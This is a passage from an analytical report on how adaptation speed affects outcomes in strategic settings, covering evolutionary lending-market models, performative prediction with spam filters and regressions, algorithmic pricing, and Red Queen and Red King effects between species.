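where d is how much more the other one earns and β, set at 0.02, is the strength of selection. With this β the imitation is noisy. A bank copies a competitor that earns 2 more per applicant 51 per cent of the time, and one that earns 2 less 49 per cent of the time.

Imitation alone can't bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more, so the model also includes rare mutations. A mutant strategy either dies out or spreads to the whole group, and its fixation probability is the chance that it spreads to the whole group. In a group of n members, a single mutant that earns d more than the others has a fixation probability of

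(1 − e^(−βd)) / (1 − e^(−nβd))

or 1/n if d is zero. Among 100 lenders, a mutant that earns 2 more takes over 4 per cent of the time, and one that earns 2 less takes over 0.08 per cent of the time. Among ten lenders, the figures are 11.9 and 8.3 per cent. Small groups are much worse at telling good strategies from bad ones.

The formula is this simple because d stays constant while the mutant spreads. If mutations are rare enough, one group finishes changing before a mutant appears in another, so the applicants don't change while a new lending threshold spreads among the banks. Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, proved that in this limit we only need to follow the states in which every group is uniform. With 100 banks, 100 Good applicants and 100 Bad ones, the full model has about a million states. Only eight of them are uniform,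 with the banks all Medium or all High, the Good applicants all adapting or all not adapting, and the Bad applicants all faking or all improving.

Mutations must be very rare for this to work. According to *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010), a population of size n is uniform most of the time only if the mutation rate is far below 1/n². For a group of 160 applicants, that means far fewer than one mutation in 25,600 revisions.

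### Ten lenders that can catch every faker

When Medium banks detect all faking, almost every starting state in the infinite-population model leads to the best outcome (Medium banks, no adapting, honest improvement). Couto and colleagues found that a market with 100 lenders also spends nearly all its time there when half the applicants are Good. With ten lenders and the same total population of 300, the market spent about 14 per cent of its time in a state with High banks, Good applicants who adapt and Bad applicants who fake.

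Under their equations, a bank that switches to High from the best outcome rejects everyone and earns 15 less per applicant than its competitors. The chance that all the others end up copying it is about 3 in 100 trillion with 100 banks and 1.8 per cent with ten. Once all the banks are High, Good applicants soon adapt and Bad ones fake, as they would with any strict bank.

The banks are slow to relax again. A Medium bank that catches fakers now lends to the same people as a High bank and earns the same, so Medium spreads only by luck, with a fixation probability of 1 in 10. Lenders are a thirtieth of the population, so only one mutation in 30 occurs among them. On average, it therefore takes 300 mutations for the banks to relax, compared with about 1,600 for the market to leave the best outcome.

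The banks classify every applicant correctly in both outcomes, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the change. But Good applicants pay to adapt, and the banks' earnings fall from 15 to 7.5 per applicant because Bad applicants no longer become able to repay.

### Imperfect classifiers and the peak near 30 lenders

When Medium banks cannot detect faking and 80 per cent of applicants are Good, both the High outcome and the Medium outcome of the original lending game are hard to leave. Couto and colleagues found that the High outcome, which brings the social cost, is more common with around 30 lenders than with fewer or more. The percentages below come from putting their parameter values into the formulas.

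| | 100 lenders | 30 lenders | 10 lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one High bank takes over in the Medium outcome | 0.08% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| Chance that one Medium bank takes over in the High outcome | almost none | 0.06% | 3.5% |
| Share of mutations that occur among lenders | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| Share of time in the High outcome | 45% | 93% | 70% |

Reducing the number of lenders has two opposing effects. Fewer lenders have to adopt a new strategy for it to take over, but new strategies also arise less often.

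When the number of lenders falls from 100 to 30, the chance that a High bank takes over in the Medium outcome rises 23-fold while the supply of mutant lenders falls by 70 per cent, so the banks abandon the Medium threshold about seven times as often. The High outcome remains hard to leave because a Medium bank there loses 10 per applicant, whereas a High bank in the Medium outcome gives up only 2. As the number of lenders falls from 30 to ten, chance starts to overcome even the larger loss. The banks leave the High outcome by this route 21 times as often but the Medium one only about 1.6 times as often, so the Medium outcome recovers some of its share.

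The peak depends on these particular payoffs. When Couto and colleagues made repaid loans much more profitable, an intermediate number of lenders gave the lowest ratio of social cost to accuracy instead of the highest. With imperfect classifiers and these payoffs, lenders earn 12 per applicant in the High outcome and 2 in the Medium one, so the number of lenders that is worst for Good applicants is close to the best for lenders.

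### Group size is not retraining speed

The finite-population paper doesn't confirm or refute the earlier finding about speed, because it never varies how often a lender revises its threshold. Every bank and every applicant has the same chance of revising at each step. The paper varies group size instead, which changes how quickly a group turns over in the two ways just described. Its results still look similar to the earlier finding, because ten lenders produce few new strategies, which resembles slow retraining, and they spend more time in the outcome they prefer than 100 lenders do.

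That finding arises because banks relax while applicants adapt, so their relative speeds matter. The rare-mutation method also removes this overlap, because one group always finishes changing before another starts. A higher retraining rate then matters only because lenders who revise more often also produce more mutants.

Couto and colleagues did not calculate the effect of this, but their equations are enough to calculate it. One can multiply by five either the lenders' transition rates or their β, which sets how strongly they respond to differences in profit. These two changes have the same effect in the deterministic model, but not in this one. The table gives the share of time spent in the High outcome, again with imperfect classifiers and 80 per cent Good applicants.

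| | 10 lenders | 100 lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 70% | 45% |
| Lenders revise five times as often | 73% | 71% |
| Lenders respond five times as strongly to profit | 94% | almost none |

More frequent revision helps the banks in both columns, which is the opposite of the deterministic result. With 100 lenders, the market leaves the Medium outcome when a High bank takes over by chance, and this happens more often when lenders revise more often. The market starts to leave the High outcome when improving spreads by chance among the Bad applicants and makes a Medium threshold profitable. The lenders' speed does not affect that first step, so faster revision increases moves into the High outcome more than moves out of it.

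A stronger response to profit helps a market with ten lenders but badly harms one with 100. With 100 lenders, it almost entirely prevents a High bank from taking over in the Medium outcome, because the other banks would have to copy a less profitable competitor. The market can still leave the High outcome, because there the banks relax only after relaxing has become profitable. With ten lenders at the original β, the market mostly leaves the High outcome because the banks copy an unprofitable Medium competitor. A stronger response blocks this exit more firmly than the exit from the Medium outcome.

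These numbers hold only for one set of payoffs and in the limit of rare mutations. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the deterministic model's result about speed carries over to a market with chance events, or that faster adaptation always has the same effect there.

### What a proper test would vary

A test of retraining speed would have to keep the number of lenders fixed and change how often they revise relative to applicants. It should vary selection strength separately, and Couto and colleagues name different selection strengths for users and institutions as future work. It should also vary the mutation rate separately, because a bank can retrain every night without trying a new kind of threshold. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) offer a template from biology in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, where they changed generation time, mutation rate, selection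 strength and population size one at a time.

Mutations would also have to be common enough for lenders and applicants to change at the same time, since the test is meant to examine the race between them. The model could then no longer be reduced to eight states. With ten lenders, 232 Good applicants and 58 Bad ones, the full model has about 151,000 states, which a computer can handle directly.

How lenders revise their thresholds also matters. Imitation poorly describes a bank that retrains on its own repayment data, because the bank can arrive at a threshold that no competitor uses. Similarly, Veller and Hayward exclude best-response behaviour from their theorem because it can bring back a strategy that has disappeared from the group.

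Finally, a test should report the market's state after a realistic period as well as its long-run shares. Veller and colleagues reported both, and some of the effects they saw after 50 generations had vanished or reversed after 50,000. They warn that games with two stable outcomes can take prohibitively long to reach their long-run behavior when populations are large and selection is strong.

The lending market has this problem even at moderate sizes. With 100 lenders and imperfect classifiers, the banks stay in the Medium outcome for about 4,000 mutations on average. If one revision in 100,000 is a mutation, each bank and applicant revises about 1.3 million times in that period, which takes more than 100,000 years at one revision a month. With ten lenders, it still takes about 10,000 years. More frequent mutations would shorten the wait, but they would also make the approximation that produced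 the shares less reliable. Unless mutations are far more frequent than this, the starting state and its basin better predict the outcome a bank will experience.

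## Spam filters and regression models: a faster decision-maker that gains

In the lending model, faster retraining often costs the banks money. Zrnic and colleagues studied a single decision-maker facing a population and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their examples, the decision-maker does at least as well when it updates much faster than the population as when it updates slowly, and sometimes both sides gain. They attribute this to which side leads and which follows, which they argue depends on how often each side updates.

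### Why the slower side leads

Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. On Monday the spammers find a wording that gets past the filter. By Monday evening the provider has retrained on the new emails and blocks them. The number of clicks the spammers get that week therefore depends almost entirely on the retrained filter. A duller email that looks more like ordinary mail might have gotten more clicks.

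The spammers do best if they choose their emails based on the filter the provider will train in response, rather than the current filter. They are therefore in the position of a Stackelberg leader, and the provider, which keeps refitting its filter to the latest emails, is the follower.

If the provider instead leaves a filter in place for many months, the roles are reversed. Spammers have time to learn which emails get through most easily, and they keep sending those until the filter changes. The provider then has to judge each filter by how well it works after spammers have adjusted to it.

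Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker reactive if it updates more often than the population, and proactive if it updates less often. They divide time into epochs, each with one update by the slower side followed by τ updates by the faster side. The population's pace is fixed, but the decision-maker chooses its own pace and therefore whether to be reactive or proactive. They have in mind large online platforms, which can monitor how quickly their data shifts and have the computing power to react almost at once.

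### What each side has to learn

Neither side knows the other's payoffs in advance, so both have to learn from experience. Let θ be the decision-maker's model and μ a summary of how the population has changed its features. The decision-maker's loss is L(μ, θ) and the population's is R(μ, θ). The decision-maker's best response to μ is θ_BR(μ), and the population's best response to θ is μ_BR(θ).

Zrnic and colleagues assume that the population consists of no-regret learners. This means that in the long run its average loss is no higher than if it had used the best single action throughout. With a proactive decision-maker, the population makes τ updates while the model θ stays the same, and the condition is

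(1/τ) Σ E[R(μ_j, θ)] − min_μ R(μ, θ) → 0 as τ → ∞

With a reactive decision-maker, the model changes in response to each μ. If θ_R(μ) is that response, the condition over T epochs becomes

(1/T) Σ E[R(μ_t, θ_R(μ_t))] − min_μ R(μ, θ_R(μ)) → 0 as T → ∞

Trial and error may be enough to meet the second condition, even without foresight. Spammers who count their clicks at the end of each week are already measuring how their emails did against the retrained filter. They only have to vary the emails and keep the versions that got more clicks.

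The first convergence result concerns a proactive decision-maker. In each epoch it deploys a slightly altered model, waits for the population to settle, records its loss and moves away from alterations that did badly. Let θ* be the model that is best for a leader. If the leader's loss L(μ_BR(θ), θ) is a convex function of θ, along with some smoothness conditions, then for large τ

(1/T) Σ E[L(μ_BR(θ_t), θ_t)] − L(μ_BR(θ*), θ*) ≤ C√d / T^(1/4)

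where d is the number of parameters in the model and C is a constant. The decision-maker's average loss approaches the best a leader can get, though slowly, since halving the bound takes 16 times as many epochs.

The second result concerns a reactive decision-maker, which only has to fit its model to the current data within each epoch. Let μ* be the best action for a population that leads. As τ and then T go to infinity,

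(1/T) Σ E[R(μ_t, θ_BR(μ_t))] → R(μ*, θ_BR(μ*))

(1/T) Σ E[L(μ_t, θ_t)] → L(μ*, θ_BR(μ*))

Both sides therefore end up with the losses they would have in a Stackelberg game led by the population. This second result applies when the faster side has nearly finished adjusting before the slower side moves again. It doesn't cover a decision-maker that is only two or five times as fast, the range Couto and colleagues examined for banks.

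### A regression in which both sides gain

In the simplest example, the decision-maker uses a single feature x to predict an outcome y, and the prediction is θx. Before anyone games the system, x has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and y equals x plus noise. Applicants want a high prediction, and each can raise x by at most B = 2 without changing y.

If everyone raises the feature by m, the decision-maker's loss in excess of what the noise makes unavoidable is

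½(1 − θ)² + ½(mθ)²

The first term is the loss from giving an informative feature too little weight, and the second is the loss from being misled by the gaming. Applicants gain mθ on average.

If the decision-maker leads, applicants raise the feature by the full 2 in response to any positive weight it announces. Its best option is to cut the weight to θ = 0.2, which leaves an excess loss of 0.40. Applicants gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.40.

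If the applicants lead, the decision-maker replies to their choice of m with the weight 1/(1 + m²), so applicants gain m/(1 + m²).

| Applicants raise the feature by | Weight the decision-maker gives it | Applicants' gain | Decision-maker's excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The applicants do best at m = 1, half the gaming they could do. If they gamed more, the decision-maker would put less weight on the feature, and they would lose more from that than they gained from the extra points. Their restraint also helps the decision-maker, because the feature remains informative. Its excess loss is 0.25, down from 0.40 when it leads, and the applicants' gain is 0.50, up from 0.40.

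The order of play makes no difference when the budget is 1 or less, because applicants use the whole budget in either role. It matters a great deal when the budget is very large, such as B = 10, where a decision-maker that leads has to ignore the feature almost completely. Its excess loss is then about 0.50, and the applicants gain only 0.10. When applicants lead, the results are the same as at B = 2.

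The example assumes that the prediction has no constant term, a restriction that most people who run regressions would not impose. With a constant term, the decision-maker would subtract the shift common to all applicants, set θ to 1 and have no excess loss in either role. The applicants would then gain nothing from restraint. The example therefore illustrates the mechanism better than it describes ordinary regression.

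### Simulated classifiers

Zrnic and colleagues' second example is closer to spam filtering. The decision-maker fits a logistic regression, a standard model for sorting cases into two classes, and only members of the negative class, such as spammers, alter their features. They proved that neither side is worse off in this setting when the population leads, whatever the original data look like.

The proof for the decision-maker takes two steps:

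L(μ*, θ_BR(μ*)) ≤ L(μ*, θ*) ≤ L(μ_BR(θ*), θ*)

The left side is the decision-maker's loss as a follower, and the right side is its loss as a leader. The first inequality holds because a follower picks its best reply, which can't be worse than using θ* against the same emails. The second holds because, for any filter, the emails that suit the spammers best are the ones that hurt the provider most.

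In the simulations, the feature averaged +2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. Each run lasted 50,000 epochs with τ = 200. The researchers varied the budget B and the base rate p, the share of cases that are positive.

At B = 2, with p at 0.1 or 0.5, both sides had lower losses when the population led. At p = 0.9 the long-run gap vanished, probably because the few manipulators hardly influence the fitted model, so holding back does not give them more weight. At B = 1 the long-run gap vanished for every p.

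A second set of simulations replaced the fixed budget with a penalty that grows with the square of the change. When the penalty was small, both sides again did better with the population leading. When it was 20 times larger, the gap shrank, and at p = 0.9 it disappeared. So the order of play matters most when this penalty is small and gaming is common.

The missing constant term matters here too, according to a calculation made for this report. With a constant, the best slope for two normal classes with a standard deviation of 1 is the distance between their averages, or 4 − m if the negative class moves by m. In Zrnic and colleagues' formulation, the population then gains m(4 − m), which rises until m = 2. At B = 2, the population would use its whole budget in either role, and the gap in the first simulations would disappear. The gap would return at budgets above 2, so the mechanism still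 works but requires a larger gaming budget.

The length of the runs is also a reason for caution. If spammers change their emails once a week, 50,000 epochs take more than 950 years. A difference can appear sooner, since Zrnic and colleagues generally found the same preference after finitely many epochs. But the slower side learns by trying random changes one epoch at a time, and real spammers and filters may change a great deal before it gets close to its best action.

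### Whether applicants would hold back

All of these results assume that the population acts as a single player choosing one action μ. Spammers and applicants usually decide individually, and in the regression example each has a strong incentive to deviate from μ.

Suppose everyone raises the feature by 1 and the decision-maker gives it a weight of 0.5. A single applicant who raises hers by 2 gains 1.0 instead of 0.5, because one person in a large population has no noticeable effect on the weight. If everyone does the same, the weight falls to 0.2 and each applicant gains 0.40. The decision-maker's excess loss returns to 0.40, the same as when the decision-maker leads.

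The restraint breaks down quickly. If a share s of applicants raise the feature by 2 and the rest by 1, the decision-maker's best weight is 1/(2 + 3s). Once s exceeds one in six, the applicants who raise it by only 1 gain less than 0.40, so they would have been better off if nobody had tried restraint.

Organised groups have the same problem unless they are very large. When everyone outside a group uses the full budget, the group gains from restraint only if it contains more than five eighths of the population. So two rival groups of equal size would both raise the feature by 2, even if all their members cooperated and each group knew exactly how the decision-maker would react. These thresholds, like the figures for people who break ranks, are this report's own calculations from Zrnic and colleagues' regression model.

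Later researchers have begun to model applicants separately. In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, the decision-maker publishes its classifier, and then the applicants play a simultaneous game in which each one's manipulation can affect the others. The paper gives conditions under which this game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium. But the decision-maker still moves first, so the paper does not show whether separate applicants could hold back when facing a decision-maker that adapts quickly.

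People do sometimes coordinate, as when ride-hailing drivers go offline together to raise fares. Without coordination, a fast decision-maker in the regression example gets 0.40, the same as a slow one.

### The same logic applied to banks

Couto and colleagues remark that Zrnic and colleagues' finding "does not entirely align" with their own, and suggest that the reason is the many competing banks in their model. This report's calculation from the lending payoffs points to a different reason. By the order-of-play argument, even a single bank should lose by being fast.

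With the payoffs from the speed experiment and 85 per cent Good applicants, a bank that leads chooses the High threshold. If it commits to High, Good applicants adapt, Bad ones fake, and the bank earns 17 per applicant. If it commits to Medium, Good applicants do nothing, Bad ones still fake, and the bank earns 9.5.

Now suppose the applicants lead. If Good applicants commit to not adapting while Bad ones fake, the bank earns nothing by choosing High and 9.5 by choosing Medium, so it chooses Medium. Good applicants then get 50 and Bad ones 49, the most either group can get in the payoff table, so the applicants have no reason to commit to anything else.

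| | Decision-maker slow, so it leads | Decision-maker fast, so the population leads |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: decision-maker's excess loss | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Regression: applicants' gain | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Lending: bank's profit per applicant | 17 | 9.5 |
| Lending: Good applicant's payoff | 45 | 50 |
| Lending: Bad applicant's payoff | −1 | 49 |

In both models the slower side leads, and the population likes to lead. The models differ in whether the decision-maker likes to follow.

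The spam filter and the bank differ at the second step of the spam filter's two-step proof, which requires that the population's best reply to any rule is also the reply that hurts the decision-maker most. This is true of spammers but not of Good loan applicants facing a High threshold. Their best reply is to adapt, and a strict bank earns its money from applicants who adapt. A bank that follows gives up its power to bring about behaviour it wants. The email provider has no such power to lose, because no filter makes spammers do what the provider would like.

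This comparison suggests that, in other cases, what a decision-maker loses by letting the population lead depends on how people respond to a strict rule. It loses nothing if the rule only provokes evasion, but may lose a great deal if the rule also induces some people to do something useful to the decision-maker.

In these two examples, the harm from speed is more robust than the benefit because it depends less on coordination. In the regression, individual applicants pursuing their own interests would abandon the outcome that makes speed attractive. Applicants have no such reason to abandon the outcome that makes speed harmful to banks. When all banks are Medium, a Good applicant who adapted would get 45 instead of 50, and a Bad one who improved would get 45 instead of 49.

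The order-of-play argument predicts the direction of the lending result better than its size, because the banks in that model do not plan ahead. Averaged over the starting states in which every Bad applicant fakes, the banks earn about 16.3 per applicant at the slow extreme, compared with 17 for a true leader, and about 12.8 at the fast extreme, compared with 9.5 for a true follower.

The number of banks still matters. Only a bank without competitors could get the leader's profit by slowing down on its own, because competing banks face a collective action problem.

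### Slow players who follow and fast players who lead

A slower learner can still fail to lead. Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, found an example in a game like the one between Ann and Ben, where each player gets 1 at their own favourite meeting place, 0.1 at the other's and nothing if they miss each other. They paired two learning algorithms, one of which split its feedback between two subroutines and so learned about half as fast as the other. Over 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds each, the faster algorithm averaged 0.70 per round and the slower one 0.36. When the researchers roughly doubled the slower algorithm's learning rate, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.53 and 0.55.

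Both algorithms began by choosing at random. The faster one settled on its favourite place first, and the slower one, still undecided, learned to go there. Xu and colleagues point out that this would not have happened if both had started strongly committed to their own favourites. The slower algorithm also only followed its current payoffs, and the two speeds differed by a factor of two, far less than the wide separation that Zrnic and colleagues assume. A slow player seems to need either a firm starting position or enough experience to learn how the other side will react.

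Studies of online prices offer some evidence that update frequency determines who leads and who follows in real markets. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe five large American online retailers, some of which update prices weekly, some daily and some within the hour. The faster retailers react to the slower ones' price changes and charge substantially less. Following can be the better role in pricing, as it can in spam filtering. In the model behind this work, from Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), the faster firm earns higher profits than the slower one when firms tend to match each other's price changes, as they usually do.

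A fast player can also avoid becoming a follower. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) distinguish reacting quickly from committing to a way of reacting. A firm that reacts instantly but can revise its pricing rule at any time is the follower, as in Zrnic and colleagues' model. A firm that reacts instantly under a rule it can't easily change has far more power, because it can push its rival into keeping prices high by threatening to undercut any price cut immediately. In some cases it earns more than its share of the profits the two firms would make by colluding.

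In the lending calculation, a fast bank loses because it lowers its threshold whenever that is profitable at the moment. A bank that retrained every night but had committed to not lowering the threshold would keep the leader's 17 per applicant, and could still use fresh data for other things, such as setting interest rates. The loss comes from being unable to refrain from responding, which quick retraining makes more likely but not inevitable.

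### Populations that are still learning

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* credits Zrnic and colleagues with showing that separate timescales can make learning more stable, but, like most later work, it keeps the decision-maker as the leader. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the standard framework assumes the population has finished adapting and doesn't specify how long this takes. Loan applicants learn about a bank's new model gradually, so the model that will be best once everyone has adapted is not the best one in the meantime. To represent this, a model of the population has to track how far the adaptation has progressed as well as which model the bank deployed last.

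Incomplete learning can also cause trouble for a decision-maker that leads. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who use common learning algorithms, which continue to try inferior actions occasionally, instead of responding perfectly. The paper constructs a case with only two possible classifiers in which the number of mistakes the decision-maker makes grows without limit, although one classifier would make none if people responded perfectly. The error rate may still be low, because people experiment less often over time. But the result shows that the decision-maker can't simply treat people who are still learning as if they had finished.

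### When both sides can choose their speed

Zrnic and colleagues let only the decision-maker choose its pace. They point out that if the population could choose too, the two sides would first compete over who leads. If both wanted to lead, each would try to be slower than the other, and they might hardly interact at all. Both want to lead in the lending example, but in the regression example the decision-maker wants to follow and the applicants want to lead, so there is no conflict.

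*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game of this kind in which two competing firms each leave pricing to an algorithm and choose only how fast it learns. In its example, both firms earn 8 if both charge a high price and lose 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Each firm does better with the low price whatever the other charges, so both algorithms eventually reach it at any learning speed. The firms still care about speed because it affects the profits they earn before then.

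Charging the low price instead of the high one gains a firm 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if its rival's price is low. Each algorithm moves towards the low price at a rate proportional to this gain, so a firm that cuts its price quickly makes its rival cut faster too. The high prices then disappear sooner, which costs both firms money. When both algorithms begin with a 90 per cent chance of charging the high price, and the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm does best with a learning rate of about 0.91. When both firms choose their own rates, each settles on about 0.48.

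The incentive reverses if undercutting gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one. In that case, a firm that cuts its price quickly slows its rival down, and each firm always wants to be faster. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues report from ongoing work that players in zero-sum games also always want to speed up, which fits Zrnic and colleagues' point that following is never worse than leading in those games.

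Speed changes where the lending market ends up, but in the pricing game it changes only how long prices stay high. In both settings, though, one side's faster movement encourages the reaction that hurts it. A firm that cuts its price quickly gives its rival more reason to cut, and a bank that relaxes its threshold quickly gives Good applicants less reason to adapt.

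## Species and social groups: when the slower side gets the larger share

Biologists were asking whether faster adaptation is an advantage long before anyone asked this about algorithms, and for decades most of them thought it was. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, trace the idea to Van Valen, who proposed that species must keep evolving just to survive against enemies that are evolving too. He named his hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. If a parasite evolves faster than its host, it can get around each new defence before the host evolves another.

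Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King Effect* that in a mutualism, a relationship from which both species gain, the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get a disproportionate share of the benefits. Biologists now call this outcome a Red King effect, and the opposite, where the faster side does better, a Red Queen effect.

### Ants and caterpillars

The caterpillars of many lycaenid butterflies produce a liquid rich in sugar and protein. Ants feed on it and protect the caterpillars from parasites. Both species gain, but each would gain more if the other gave more and took less.

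Bergstrom and Lachmann reduce this to a game in which each animal is either generous or selfish. With their payoffs, and the ant's payoff first, the game is

| | Caterpillar: generous | Caterpillar: selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Ant: generous** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| **Ant: selfish** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

An animal does best by being selfish towards a generous partner and generous towards a selfish one. This gives two stable outcomes, one where all the ants are selfish and all the caterpillars are generous, and one where the roles are reversed. Each species earns 2 in the outcome where it is selfish and 1 in the other, so this is the same kind of game as the lending model.

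Let x be the share of ants that are generous, y the share of caterpillars that are generous, and r the speed of the caterpillars relative to the ants. The replicator dynamics are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 1.5y)

dy/dt = r · y(1 − y)(1 − 1.5x)

In both species, generosity spreads while fewer than two thirds of the partners are generous, and selfishness spreads once more than two thirds are.

Suppose that half of the ants and 30 per cent of the caterpillars start out generous. Members of both species then do better by being generous, so both shares rise. Once the share in one species passes two thirds, members of the other do better by being selfish. If both species evolve at the same speed, the ants reach two thirds first, because they start closer to it and an ant gains 0.55 by being generous, while a caterpillar gains only 0.25. Every caterpillar then ends up with 2 and every ant with 1. But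 according to the formula that gave the separatrix in the lending model, if the caterpillars evolve more than about five times as fast as the ants, they reach two thirds first and end up with 1 each.

From other starting states, adapting faster helps. If 80 per cent of the ants and 90 per cent of the caterpillars are generous at first, selfish individuals do better than generous ones in both species, and the species that becomes mostly selfish first gets the better outcome. The ants do so when both species adapt at the same speed, but the caterpillars do if they adapt more than about four times as fast as the ants.

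The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) gives the same explanation, that speed helps when most pairs are generous on both sides and hurts when most are selfish on both sides. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares the second case to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still swerve. The slow species does not plan this, but its partner is in much the same position as the other driver.

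With these payoffs, speed hurts in more starting states than it helps. The table gives the share of starting states from which the faster species reaches its preferred outcome. It also shows the effect of lowering the payoff to two generous partners from 1.5.

| Payoff when both are generous | Equal speeds | 8 times as fast | Speed without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
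| 0.5 | 50% | 56% | 60% |

Biologists usually ask which species gets more, not whether the faster species would have done better by adapting more slowly. In a symmetric game the two questions have the same answer, because at equal speeds each species gets its preferred outcome from half of the starting states. So in the first row, faster adaptation backfires under the definition used for banks.

Adapting faster hurts a species when more than half of its partners must be generous before selfishness pays, and helps when this threshold is below half. A species that adapts almost instantly treats the other as fixed, so it becomes selfish only if enough of its partners are already generous. Here that means more than two thirds of them, which is true of only a third of starting states. If two generous partners earned just 0.5 each, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent, and a very fast species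 would get the larger share from 60 per cent of starting states.

Bergstrom and Lachmann also found that population structure, meaning that animals live in partly separate places, increases the slow species' advantage. The Max Planck Society explains that each species multiplies fastest where it is selfish and its partners are generous, so most of the individuals that spread to new places are selfish. When the two species meet there, both are selfish, and the one that changes first loses out.

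In the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002), Bergstrom said that he did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution, and that finding out how important the effect is would take much more work. One obstacle to such selection is that the benefit goes to the whole species. A single caterpillar that stays selfish while the ants are mostly selfish goes without protection, much as a single strict bank loses money while the others lend.

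### A slow partner that gives almost nothing back

In Bergstrom and Lachmann's game, neither side gains by cheating once an outcome has been reached. In many mutualisms, though, a partner can always gain by taking the benefit and giving nothing in return, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, found that adapting faster can harm the faster side even more in such cases.

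Their example is a host with many symbionts living inside it, such as a legume with nitrogen-fixing bacteria in its roots. Let s be how much a symbiont helps its host and h how much the host helps the symbiont, each from 0 to 1. Full help gives the recipient 4 and takes 1 from the giver, so the symbiont's net gain is 4h − s and the host's is 4s − h. If both help fully, each gains 3.

Suppose the host returns a fixed fraction a of the help it gets, so that h = as. The symbiont then earns (4a − 1)s. As long as a is above one quarter, the symbiont earns more by helping more, and one that adapts quickly ends up helping as much as it can. The host then earns 4 − a. It therefore does best as what Frean and Abraham call a miser, returning only slightly more than a quarter, which earns it almost 3.75 and leaves the symbiont with almost nothing.

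They checked the argument with a simulation of 100 hosts, each with 25 symbionts. The rules of both species could change by mutation, but the symbionts went through 25 generations for every host that was replaced. Misers came to dominate among the hosts, and nearly all the symbionts helped almost unconditionally. After about 20 host generations, the symbionts were earning less than a tenth as much as the hosts.

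The host responds at once to what each symbiont does, but the rule behind its response changes slowly. Brown and MacKay's pricing firm gets its power from the same combination of a fast reaction and a rule that is hard to change. The host also has to respond to each symbiont individually. When Frean and Abraham made hosts respond to the average symbiont instead, both species quickly stopped helping, because a symbiont no longer lost anything by helping less.

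Real hosts may have less power than the simulated ones. In the simulation, symbionts can't leave, and every host has the same number of them however little it gives. Frean and Abraham point out that a symbiont that could go elsewhere would be in a stronger position, like a worker who can change employers, and that a host that gave little might support fewer symbionts and do worse as a result.

### Larger groups can reverse the result

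Several ants usually attend a caterpillar, and *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2012) shows that the number of players can matter a great deal. In its model, one generous individual is enough to give everyone in the group a benefit of 2, and the generous individuals share a cost of 1. With two players, this is the game in the table above, and a species that evolves at an eighth of the other's speed has the larger basin.

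The result changes when each individual interacts with 19 members of the other species at once. In a group that large, somebody is likely to be generous anyway, so selfishness becomes the better strategy once 6.3 per cent of partners are generous, down from 67 per cent. In nearly all starting states, both species are above that level. Both then move towards selfishness, and the faster one gets there first. With the same eightfold difference in speed, most starting states now lead to the outcome that favours the fast species.

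Group size matters even with far fewer than 20 players. If each member of the fast species deals with two members of the slow species instead of one, the threshold for the fast species falls from 67 to 44 per cent.

*The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) starts from a group game in which the faster species gets more, again with an eightfold difference in speed, and adds an extra reward for individuals that cooperate. As the reward grew, the advantage passed to the slower species, because selfish individuals now did better than generous ones only when a larger share of their partners were generous. Unequal rewards and unequal numbers of partners could also shift the advantage. In their simulations, a slow host dominated fast symbionts when one host interacted with many of them, but the symbionts dominated when many hosts interacted with many symbionts.

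Gao and colleagues also found that unequal rewards or group sizes can divide the benefits unevenly even when both species evolve at the same speed. So a biologist who finds a slowly evolving species getting most of the benefit in nature can't conclude that its slowness is the reason.

### What makes a species fast

All these models except Frean and Abraham's simulation represent speed by a single multiplier. But a species can evolve faster because it has shorter generations, more mutations, a larger population or stronger selection, meaning that an individual's payoff has more influence on how much it reproduces. Veller and colleagues varied these four factors separately in finite populations, using Bergstrom and Lachmann's game and a game of pure conflict. In the conflict game, one side earns 1 if their strategies match and the other earns 1 if they don't, as when a parasite has to match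 its host's defences.

The table shows whether being faster helps in the short run (about 50 generations) and in the long run, after chance events have moved the system between outcomes many times.

| Source of the speed | Conflict | Mutualism, 0.5 if both generous | Mutualism, 1.5 if both generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | helps, helps | helps, no effect | hurts, no effect |
| More mutations | no effect, helps | no effect, no effect | no effect, no effect |
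| Stronger selection | helps, helps | helps, hurts | hurts, helps |
| Larger population | helps, helps | helps, hurts | hurts, helps |

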